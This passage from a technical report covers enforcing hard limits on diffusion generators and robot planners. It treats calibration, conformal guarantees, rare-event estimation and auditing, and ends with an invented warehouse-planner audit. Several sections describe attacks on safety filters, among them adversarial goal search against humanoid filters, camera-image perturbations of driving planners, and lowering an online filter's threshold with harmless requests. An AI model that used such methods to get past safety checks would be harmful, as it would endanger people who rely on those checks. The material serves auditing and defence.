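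Learned limits for images have failed in a similar way. Gadginmath and colleagues tried neural classifiers and CLIP scores as barrier functions for limits on an image's meaning, but these attempts failed on several occasions. The classifiers sometimes gave unsafe images a high safety score, so the barrier condition already held and the sampler made no correction.

Zampini, Christopher and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Constrained Generation With Stable Diffusion Models*, used a classifier to keep Mickey Mouse, which they treated as copyright-protected, out of generated cartoons. If an early, noisy version of the image resembled Mickey, they moved it towards Jerry, the mouse from *Tom and Jerry*. This correction cut the share of images showing Mickey from 33% to 10%, which is a useful reduction but far from a hard limit. The researchers say the remaining 10% is in line with the classifier's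 accuracy. The correction also stops early in sampling, so later steps can bring the character back.

### Limits that pass through a decoder

The version of Stable Diffusion that Gadginmath and colleagues tested refines a code z of 16,384 numbers, which a decoder D turns into an image of 786,432 numbers. An engineer can apply a limit to either the code or the image.

Suppose the engineer encodes a picture of a window and requires part of the code z to match the encoding. Even if the match is exact, the decoded window is only as accurate as the encoder and decoder allow. If encoding and decoding can change a pixel's brightness by up to 0.05, a limit on brightness needs a margin of 0.05. Test images can show the typical size of this error, but an optimiser may choose codes where it is larger.

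Applying the limit to the decoded image means requiring h(D(z)) to be at least 0. Any code that meets this condition produces a compliant image, so no separate allowance for the decoder is needed, but finding such a code becomes the difficulty. Gadginmath and colleagues tried this by asking for a bedroom with a particular window in one corner. At every sampling step, their program backpropagated the gradient of the limit through the decoder. A distinct region appeared in the right place, but it was blurred, had the wrong colours and blended into the surroundings.

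They blame the decoder, which has reconstruction errors and isn't invertible. But by their own definition, any final code with h(D(z)) at least 0 decodes to a compliant image, even if D is not invertible, so the sampler evidently never reached such a code. One possible reason is the linear approximation, which becomes less accurate when a decoder bends the boundary. Another is that no suitable code exists. In their earlier tests, the window measured 50 by 70 pixels, or 10,500 colour values. In Stable Diffusion, an area of that size corresponds to only about 220 numbers in the code, which can't in general reproduce 10,500 chosen values within a tight tolerance.

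A less detailed limit is easier to meet. Zampini and colleagues, for example, generated images of porous materials and required a specified share of dark pixels. Their method corrects the latent code during sampling.

1. Decode the current code into an image.
2. Add up the image's violation and a penalty for how far the correction has moved it.
3. Adjust the code to reduce this sum, using gradients through the decoder.
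4. Repeat until the result is within a tolerance, then continue denoising.

They report that the images met the required share exactly. When they only described the share in a text prompt, 31.6% of images came within 10% of it. The required share is a single condition on the whole image, so it leaves the sampler far more freedom than thousands of fixed pixels do.

The exact compliance on this task is a test result, not a certificate. Zampini and colleagues claim a certificate because they treat the constraint as convex, but a fixed share of dark pixels is not a convex constraint, as explained earlier. Even if the set of allowed images were convex, the set of codes that decode into it might not be.

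The same researchers designed small cellular structures that had to respond to compression in a prescribed way. They measured the limit with Abaqus, an engineering simulator that supplies no gradients, so the program simulated ten slightly altered copies of each structure to estimate which changes would help. Five corrections took about two and a half minutes and gave a mean squared error of 1.4, compared with 6.4 for an earlier specialised method. Abaqus is much better grounded than a learned score, but the researchers used it both to guide the corrections and to evaluate the results. A mistake in the simulation would affect both, and only measurements on physical samples could reveal it.

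For limits on pixels, Gadginmath and colleagues suggest a final correction after decoding. If the limit is on the share of dark pixels, the correction can be the simple projection described earlier. A program can also copy the window into the image, though this may leave a visible seam. The final check has to run on the image the user receives, after any compression.

### When the obstacle is somewhere else

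A robot's limit depends on the room as well as on the path. Let s be the true position of the pillar and ŝ the position the sensors report. The planner can prove only that h(x, ŝ) is large enough, so even a correct proof applies to the reported position and may not hold for the true one. Suppose the planner certifies a path with a margin of 3 centimetres, but the pillar is 5 centimetres closer to the path than reported. The robot then comes 2 centimetres inside the limit and may hit the pillar.

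If the position error is bounded, the margin can include that bound. In the earlier example, solver and tracking errors required a planned distance of 1.04 metres. Adding 5 centimetres for sensor error raises it to 1.09 metres.

Sensor errors seldom have a strict bound. If the error towards the path is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 centimetres, it exceeds 5 centimetres in about 0.6% of measurements, which is nearly four times a minute at ten independent measurements a second. Averaging the measurements helps if the errors are independent, but it doesn't remove the constant error of a miscalibrated camera. No margin around detected obstacles protects against an obstacle that the sensors miss entirely, such as a glass door.

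Planning can also favour routes that the sensor makes look better than they are. Suppose a robot can choose among 20 gaps that are all exactly 2 metres wide, and it measures each width with a standard deviation of 5 centimetres. A planner that prefers wide gaps will choose the one that looks widest, which on average appears about 9 centimetres wider than it is. The error on the chosen route therefore tends to be larger than the sensor's average error. An adversary can increase the error by placing a mirror or a misleading picture where it changes the estimate most.

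An exact limit that depends only on the output x doesn't have this problem. For example, a program can check JSON syntax, a 500-dollar cap on a payment or the total mass in a simulated fluid from x. Because h doesn't depend on the prompt, the user or the room, changing them can't make an accepted output break the limit.

The wording of a limit can determine whether it depends only on the output. "Pay at most 500 dollars" does, but "Pay no more than the invoice amount" also depends on an invoice, which the system may misread and an attacker may forge. Where possible, a designer can add an exact limit on the output as a backstop. For example, if a robot's obstacle map may be wrong, a speed cap doesn't prevent a collision but does limit its force.

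### Calibrating a score with known cases

If a score's error has no useful bound, people can compare the score with the truth on a sample of outputs. Conformal risk control uses this comparison to bound the average violation rate. Suppose a learned model scores each output, with higher scores meaning safer, and the system returns only outputs that score at least λ.

1. Collect n outputs from the complete system and have people judge whether each one breaks the limit.
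2. For each possible λ, count the violating outputs that would pass, and call this number V(λ).
3. Choose the lowest λ for which (V(λ) + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target α.
4. Withhold every new output that scores below λ.

The probability that the system returns a violation on the next request is then at most α. With 999 judged outputs and a target of 1%, the threshold may let through up to nine violations. With fewer than 99 judged outputs at the same target, even a threshold that blocks every known violation fails the test in step 3, so the system has to withhold everything. A target of one in a million requires at least 999,999 judged outputs.

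The extra 1 in the formula stands for the new output, whose status is unknown. If its status were known and the threshold were chosen using all n + 1 outputs, at most a share α of them would be returned violations. If each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to be the new one, the chance that the new output is a returned violation is then at most α. The real procedure counts the new output as a returned violation, so its threshold is at least as strict.

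"Equally likely to be the new one" is the crucial assumption. Statisticians call the outputs exchangeable if every order of them is equally probable, as it is for independent draws from one distribution. The score can be arbitrarily bad, because a useless score only makes the system withhold more.

The probability is an average over possible calibration samples as well as requests, so it has the drawback of averages described earlier. The labels must also reflect the actual limit. If InferenceGuard's cost model supplied them, the guarantee would again apply only to that model's score.

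### How optimisation breaks the calibration

Suppose an engineer calibrates a filter to a violation rate of 1% and then trains the generator for higher reward. The generator's outputs no longer come from the distribution that supplied the calibration data. If training makes no output more than 50 times as likely, the cap on the probability ratio, described earlier, limits the violation rate to 50%. The rate reaches that limit if every violation that passes the filter becomes 50 times as likely.

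The cap can also restore a guarantee. An engineer who knows that no output will become more than 50 times likelier can calibrate to 0.02% instead of 1%, which takes at least 4,999 judged outputs. This works even if the optimiser has access to the calibration data, because the cap applies to every output. The training or selection method must enforce the cap.

Knowing only that the new distribution is close to the old one in KL divergence is much less useful. If the divergence can be as large as 0.1 nats, the engineer would have to calibrate to a rate of about one in six million to keep the rate below 1% after the shift.

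### Reweighting the calibration data

If the engineer knows how much likelier each output has become, a better correction is possible. The idea is to give more weight to calibration examples that the optimised system would produce more often. For an input x, the weight is

w(x) = probability of x in use / probability of x in calibration

Fannjiang and colleagues use such weights to build a confidence set for a new protein's predicted property. With a target of 90%, the set contains the true value at least 90% of the time. The basic procedure tests each possible value y in turn.

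1. Add the new protein to the data as if its measured value were y.
2. Leave out one protein at a time, train a model on the others, and record its error on the protein left out.
3. Weight each error by w and find the level that covers 90% of the total weight.
4. Keep y in the set if the new protein's error does not exceed this level.

With equal weights, this is ordinary conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeable data. Other researchers had already introduced the weights for cases where the new inputs follow a different distribution that doesn't depend on the data. In protein design, the distribution of new inputs does depend on the data, because the engineer chooses new proteins with a model trained on the same measurements. Fannjiang and colleagues call this feedback covariate shift.

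The method handles the feedback by recomputing the design distribution for each protein left out. If protein 17 had swapped places with the new design, the engineer would have trained a slightly different model on the changed training set and sampled proteins with slightly different probabilities. The weight for protein 17 uses those probabilities. The guarantee holds for any prediction model and any number of training examples.

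Their experiments used fluorescent proteins that vary at 13 positions, with two options at each. Earlier researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations, so the true value of every possible design was known. They trained the model on 96, 192 or 384 randomly chosen proteins, then sampled a design with probability proportional to exp(λ·prediction), which has the same form as the optimum under a KL penalty. If the predictions span a range of 1.5, the protein with the highest prediction is about 20 times as likely to be sampled as the one with the lowest when λ is 2, and about 8,100 times as likely when λ is 6.

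Testing every value separately would be slow, since 96 training examples and a grid of 111 possible values would require training 10,767 models for one design. Ridge regression, a type of linear model, needs only 97 models because each prediction changes linearly with y. With plenty of data, the engineer can instead train the model on one part and calibrate on another. This fixes the design distribution before calibration begins, so the simpler weights are valid.

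An engineer can use confidence sets to enforce a limit by building only the proteins whose entire set lies on the permitted side. With 90% sets, the chance that a design passes this test and still breaks the limit is at most 10%. The share of passing designs that break the limit can be higher. If one design in five passes, up to half of those could break it.

### What the correction has to know

Reweighting requires the probability of each input under both distributions. Protein designers often know these probabilities because they know how the laboratory generated the training sequences and they choose the sampling rule themselves. If a program improves a design through many small random changes, the final probabilities have no formula, but Fannjiang and colleagues point out that designers can estimate them by running the procedure many times.

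The training distribution must also give some probability to everything the design procedure might produce, or the weights are undefined. The relationship between input and outcome must also stay the same. This assumption is reasonable for a protein's brightness under fixed laboratory conditions, but not for a robot's stopping distance after the floor has been polished.

Even with correct weights, a large shift makes the prediction set less informative. If a new design has a weight of 50 and 99 calibration examples have an average weight of 1, the design carries about a third of the total weight, and the 90% set has to include every possible value. The set needs at least 450 examples to exclude any value.

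For a language model, the probability ratio of an answer is the product of its tokens' ratios, so small differences compound. Suppose the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. Over 500 tokens, the weights become so unequal that 1,000 calibration answers give only about as much information as seven equally weighted ones. The ratio also accounts only for changes in the model. If users or attackers change the prompts, the correction also needs the probability of each prompt before and after the change, which nobody knows for an attacker.

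The theorem assumes that the training data are independent draws from one distribution. This is no longer true once the engineer measures the first designs and adds them to the data, so a correction for the next round also has to account for how the engineer chose the designs in every earlier round.

Fannjiang and colleagues also cite methods for shifts of unknown form. Some assume that the new distribution lies within a stated distance of the old one, so the engineer has to justify that distance. Others adjust the system online as outcomes arrive. These need no model of the shift, but someone has to find out the true outcome after each use.

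A simple online rule illustrates the kind of guarantee such a method can give. Suppose the score runs from 0 to 1 and the target violation rate is 1%. The program raises the threshold by 0.099 after every returned violation and lowers it by 0.001 after every other request. A threshold above 1 blocks everything, so the threshold cannot exceed 1.1. Over 10,000 requests, there can therefore be at most 111 violations, or 1.11%, whatever the inputs are.

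This bound holds even against an attacker, but it allows violations before the threshold adjusts. An attacker can also send 500 harmless requests to lower the threshold by 0.5 and then send a harmful one. That may be acceptable for a service that can tolerate an occasional bad answer, but if every output must stay within the limit, the program needs an exact check or a proven bound on its measurement error.

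## Testing a claimed guarantee

Suppliers often reduce a guarantee to one figure, such as "100% constraint satisfaction". The first question is whether the figure comes from a proof or a test. A proof needs to be checked against the code that runs, because that code may not satisfy the proof's assumptions. Test results should be reported with the sample size and who chose the samples.

### What clean samples show

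If each independent sample breaks the limit with probability p, then n samples contain no violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so 500 samples without a violation support a violation rate below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below one in a million takes about three million samples without a violation.

Gadginmath and colleagues drew 500 images for each tightening schedule, mainly to measure image quality, and ran 100 robot episodes. They found no violations, which supports a violation rate below about 0.6% for each schedule and below about 3% for the robot episodes. All the images had to contain the same window, so they provide no evidence about other limits.

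A good test report gives the number of runs and a confidence interval. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) reports both for a filter on a simulated four-legged robot that jumps over gaps. The robot succeeded in 86.9% of 1,000 episodes, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 85% to 89%.

Finding no violations in random samples provides almost no evidence about outputs that an optimiser selects. Suppose the true violation rate is 0.1%. A test of 500 samples has a 61% chance of finding no violation. If violating outputs score highest, picking the best of 1,000 returns a violation 63% of the time, in line with the best-of-n bound described earlier. An optimiser that chooses the inputs or the starting noise directly can produce violations even more often, because it isn't limited to outputs that random draws would produce.

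### Searching for violations

An auditor can test a claimed guarantee by searching for outputs that violate the constraint, as an optimiser would. The search should run the whole system, including its projection or correction step, because attacking the generator alone would mostly find outputs that this step repairs. A separate program should check the final output against the true limit. The auditor may vary anything that the threat model lets an adversary choose, such as prompts, goals or obstacle positions. This includes the starting noise if users can pick a random seed or select among outputs.

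*Safe Real-Time Policy Steering via Noise-Space Trajectory Optimization for One-Step Generative Policies* (2026) describes two existing methods, DNO and D-Flow, that adjust a model's starting noise using gradients through the denoising steps. Engineers use such methods to improve outputs or satisfy constraints, but an auditor could use them to search for noise that makes the model violate a constraint. No published study appears to have done this with a projected or barrier-corrected generator.

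Gradients can also fail at the correction step. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that projection onto a boundary can eliminate the gradient and leave the optimiser stuck. Different raw outputs can project to the same point, so the search may have no gradient to follow towards a violation. A gradient search that finds no violation is therefore weak evidence that the guarantee holds. The auditor can instead maximise something that still varies, such as the solver's running time or the length of the correction, or use a search that needs no gradients.

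The closest published test is *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which attacked seven safety filters for humanoid robots using only ordinary requests. The attacker knows the filter's settings, the obstacles and the robot's next task, and inserts one extra goal before that task. The robot can reach the extra goal safely, and could have completed the original task without it, but fails when it attempts one after the other.

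1. Draw a batch of extra goals at random and discard any that the robot can't reach safely.
2. Simulate the original task after each remaining goal.
3. Give 2 points for a collision, 1 for a time-out and 0 for success, then subtract the clearance from the obstacle.
4. Draw the next batch near the goals with the highest scores, and repeat until the search has used 125 simulations.

Across the test scenarios, 65.5% of the goals this search tried caused a failure, compared with 35.2% of random goals. A search took about an hour on average. The researchers also reproduced one failure per filter on a real Unitree G1 robot, in tests limited to its upper body and fixed obstacles.

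These figures don't show how often robots fail in use, because Bao and colleagues chose only scenarios in which they already knew an attack would work. They say they can't estimate how common such scenarios are. They also count a robot that gets stuck as a failure, so 65.5% is not a collision rate. The report gives 35 scenarios in the text but 40 in the results, and the abstract gives three times as many attacks as random search, but the results show 1.86 times.

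The explanation for the failures is more useful to an auditor than the failure rates. Each filter has a setting for how strongly the robot must move away from danger. Suppose an arm approaches an obstacle at 1 metre per second with 5 centimetres to spare. To stop in time, it must decelerate at 10 metres per second squared or more. If the setting requires only 8, the arm can satisfy the filter and still hit the obstacle. If it requires 12 and the joints can produce only 11, no command meets the condition. In one real case, raising the setting first prevented the collision and then allowed the attack to succeed again, because a different part of the arm became the nearest to the obstacle and could not respond strongly enough. Testing tasks one at a time would have missed this, so an auditor should test sequences of tasks.

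In a second study, *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four generative driving planners that have no hard check. They optimised changes to the front-camera image of at most 8 brightness levels out of 255 per pixel, and collision rates reached 25.8% to 50.7%. The planners use neural networks to score a fixed set of candidate paths, then follow the highest-scoring one. Two of them include a network that predicts collisions, but none checks the chosen path geometrically. The study therefore does not test projection or barrier methods, though it does show that a search for violations should include sensor inputs. *GUARDIAN* (2026) reports that attacks can also cause violations in controllers that estimate their state with a neural network, unless a filter allows for the estimation error.

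Even a thorough search can miss a violation, and only a complete verifier, where one is feasible, can rule violations out.

### Estimating a very small rate

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* that finding a violation doesn't show how often it happens. The rate still matters when users draw outputs without trying to cause harm, and two methods can estimate it with far fewer samples than plain testing.

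Importance sampling draws from a changed system that breaks the limit more often, then corrects for the change by weighting each violation y by p(y)/q(y), where p is the probability under the original system and q is the probability under the changed one. Suppose a violation has probability one in ten million under the original system and 10% under the changed one. Each occurrence then counts as one millionth of a violation, and the average over all draws recovers one in ten million. For a planner or image generator, the auditor can apply the same correction to the random noise, whose distribution is known exactly.

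Yang and colleagues obtain q by altering a language model's weights. They tested more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion, on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. For one family of events rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. With 128 samples on the smaller model, the 95th-percentile error for such events still averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16.

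The main danger is that q rarely produces one kind of violation, which makes the estimate too low. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) gives an example with three separate failure regions, where a standard adaptive method missed the third and gave a biased probability. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) limits this error by mixing the original distribution into q. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no violation can have a weight above 10, which makes a rigorous upper bound possible. But if such a test finds no violations, its upper bound is ten times as high as the same number of samples from the original distribution would give.

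Importance splitting reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones.

1. Run the system 1,000 times and record how close each run came to a violation.
2. Keep the closest 10% and note their cut-off.
3. Make altered copies of these runs, using random changes that preserve the original distribution of the noise, and reject any copy that falls back across the cut-off.
4. Repeat with a stricter cut-off until it reaches the limit itself, then multiply the shares.

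Six stages with a probability of 10% each give an overall probability of one in a million, estimated from about 6,000 runs. Because the copies are related, the estimate is less precise than it would be if the runs were independent.

The method needs a score for how close an output is to a violation, which *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) calls an importance function. For a corrected generator, h(x) can be a poor choice because projection leaves many outputs exactly on the boundary. The size of the correction or the solver's remaining error may rank those outputs better. Text has no obvious score of this kind, so *SCARCE* (2026) learns one from data to estimate how often language models violate a safety policy.

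### Faults in the running program

Logs and deliberate sabotage can expose faults that sampling would take months to reach.

Solver time-outs are the easiest failures to overlook, because a solver that stops early still holds an unfinished solution, which the program may use. If one call in a thousand times out and the program makes ten calls a second, it could use an unfinished solution about every 100 seconds. An auditor should ask for the solver's status on every call and the output that followed each failure, then cut the time limit sharply and check what the system returns.

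A solver can also report success while leaving a small violation within its numerical tolerance. Gadginmath and colleagues compute corrections with an iterative solver, OSQP, although the corrections in their image tests have an exact formula. Recomputing h for the final outputs with exact fractions or higher precision would reveal such violations as a cluster of values just below 0.

Rounding after the check can also push an output over the limit, because corrected outputs tend to finish close to it. In the window test, the squared colour error of a pixel could be at most 0.005, with brightness running from −1 to 1. Saving the picture in an ordinary format with 256 brightness levels can raise an error of just under 0.005 to almost 0.006. The auditor can catch this by rechecking the saved file. Rounding can also cause errors in the check itself, as Tobler and colleagues found in a robustness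 certifier.

If no feasible output exists, the system needs a safe default. Some of the filters that Bao and colleagues tested never report an infeasible problem, because they add an allowance to each constraint and only penalise its size. The solver then reports success even though its command violates the original constraint. Testers can detect this by logging the allowances or by giving the system an impossible case, such as a robot surrounded by obstacles. The default needs its own test, since Bao and colleagues warn that an emergency stop can make a humanoid robot fall.

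Finally, the program may check something other than what it uses. Earlier examples include checking waypoints instead of the lines between them, and checking denoising steps instead of the robot's motion, which *PC-Diffuser* criticises. The program may also check the right thing using outdated data. *Physical AI* (2026) lists fresh state estimates among the things a safety filter needs. The auditor should record exactly what reached the motors or the user, along with the true state at that moment, and run an independent check on the recording.

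### An invented audit

In this invented example, a supplier sells a planner for warehouse robots and claims "100% collision-free paths, with no violations in 10,000 tests". A diffusion model proposes waypoints half a metre apart, and a solver with a 50-millisecond time limit moves each one to at least 1 metre from every pillar's centre.

The auditor first asks the supplier to state the claim in full. The limit applies to waypoints on the planned path, and the supplier has no proof, no threat model and no default for a failed search. Taken at face value, 10,000 tests without a violation support a violation rate below 0.03% in similar warehouses. A fleet that plans 100,000 paths a day could still produce up to 30 violations in that time.

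Next, the auditor checks the recorded paths with a separate checker that includes the lines between waypoints, and finds 14 violations. When two neighbouring waypoints lie exactly 1 metre from a pillar's centre, the line between them can pass 3.2 centimetres inside the limit. The violation rate in the supplier's own data is therefore 0.14%, with a 95% interval of about 0.08% to 0.23%.

The logs also contain two solver time-outs, both harmless because the robot was on open floor. The auditor follows these up by searching for starting points, goals and pillar positions that make the solver slow. In 2,000 simulations, the search finds 37 layouts in which the solver times out and the robot receives a path straight through a pillar. In a last test, the auditor surrounds the robot with pillars, and the planner still sends a path.

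The auditor concludes that the claim is false as written, and that the planner has no guarantee against someone who can arrange the warehouse or choose the tasks. The auditor asks for a sound check of the entire path, with margins for sensor and tracking errors, as the last step before commands reach the motors. If the check fails or time runs out, the robot must carry out a braking manoeuvre that it has already verified. The supplier must then prove that the check and the braking manoeuvre are safe within stated error bounds, and rerun the tests with the 14 recorded cases, the 37 layouts and the surrounded robot. One unsafe motion within those bounds would be enough to reject the new claim.
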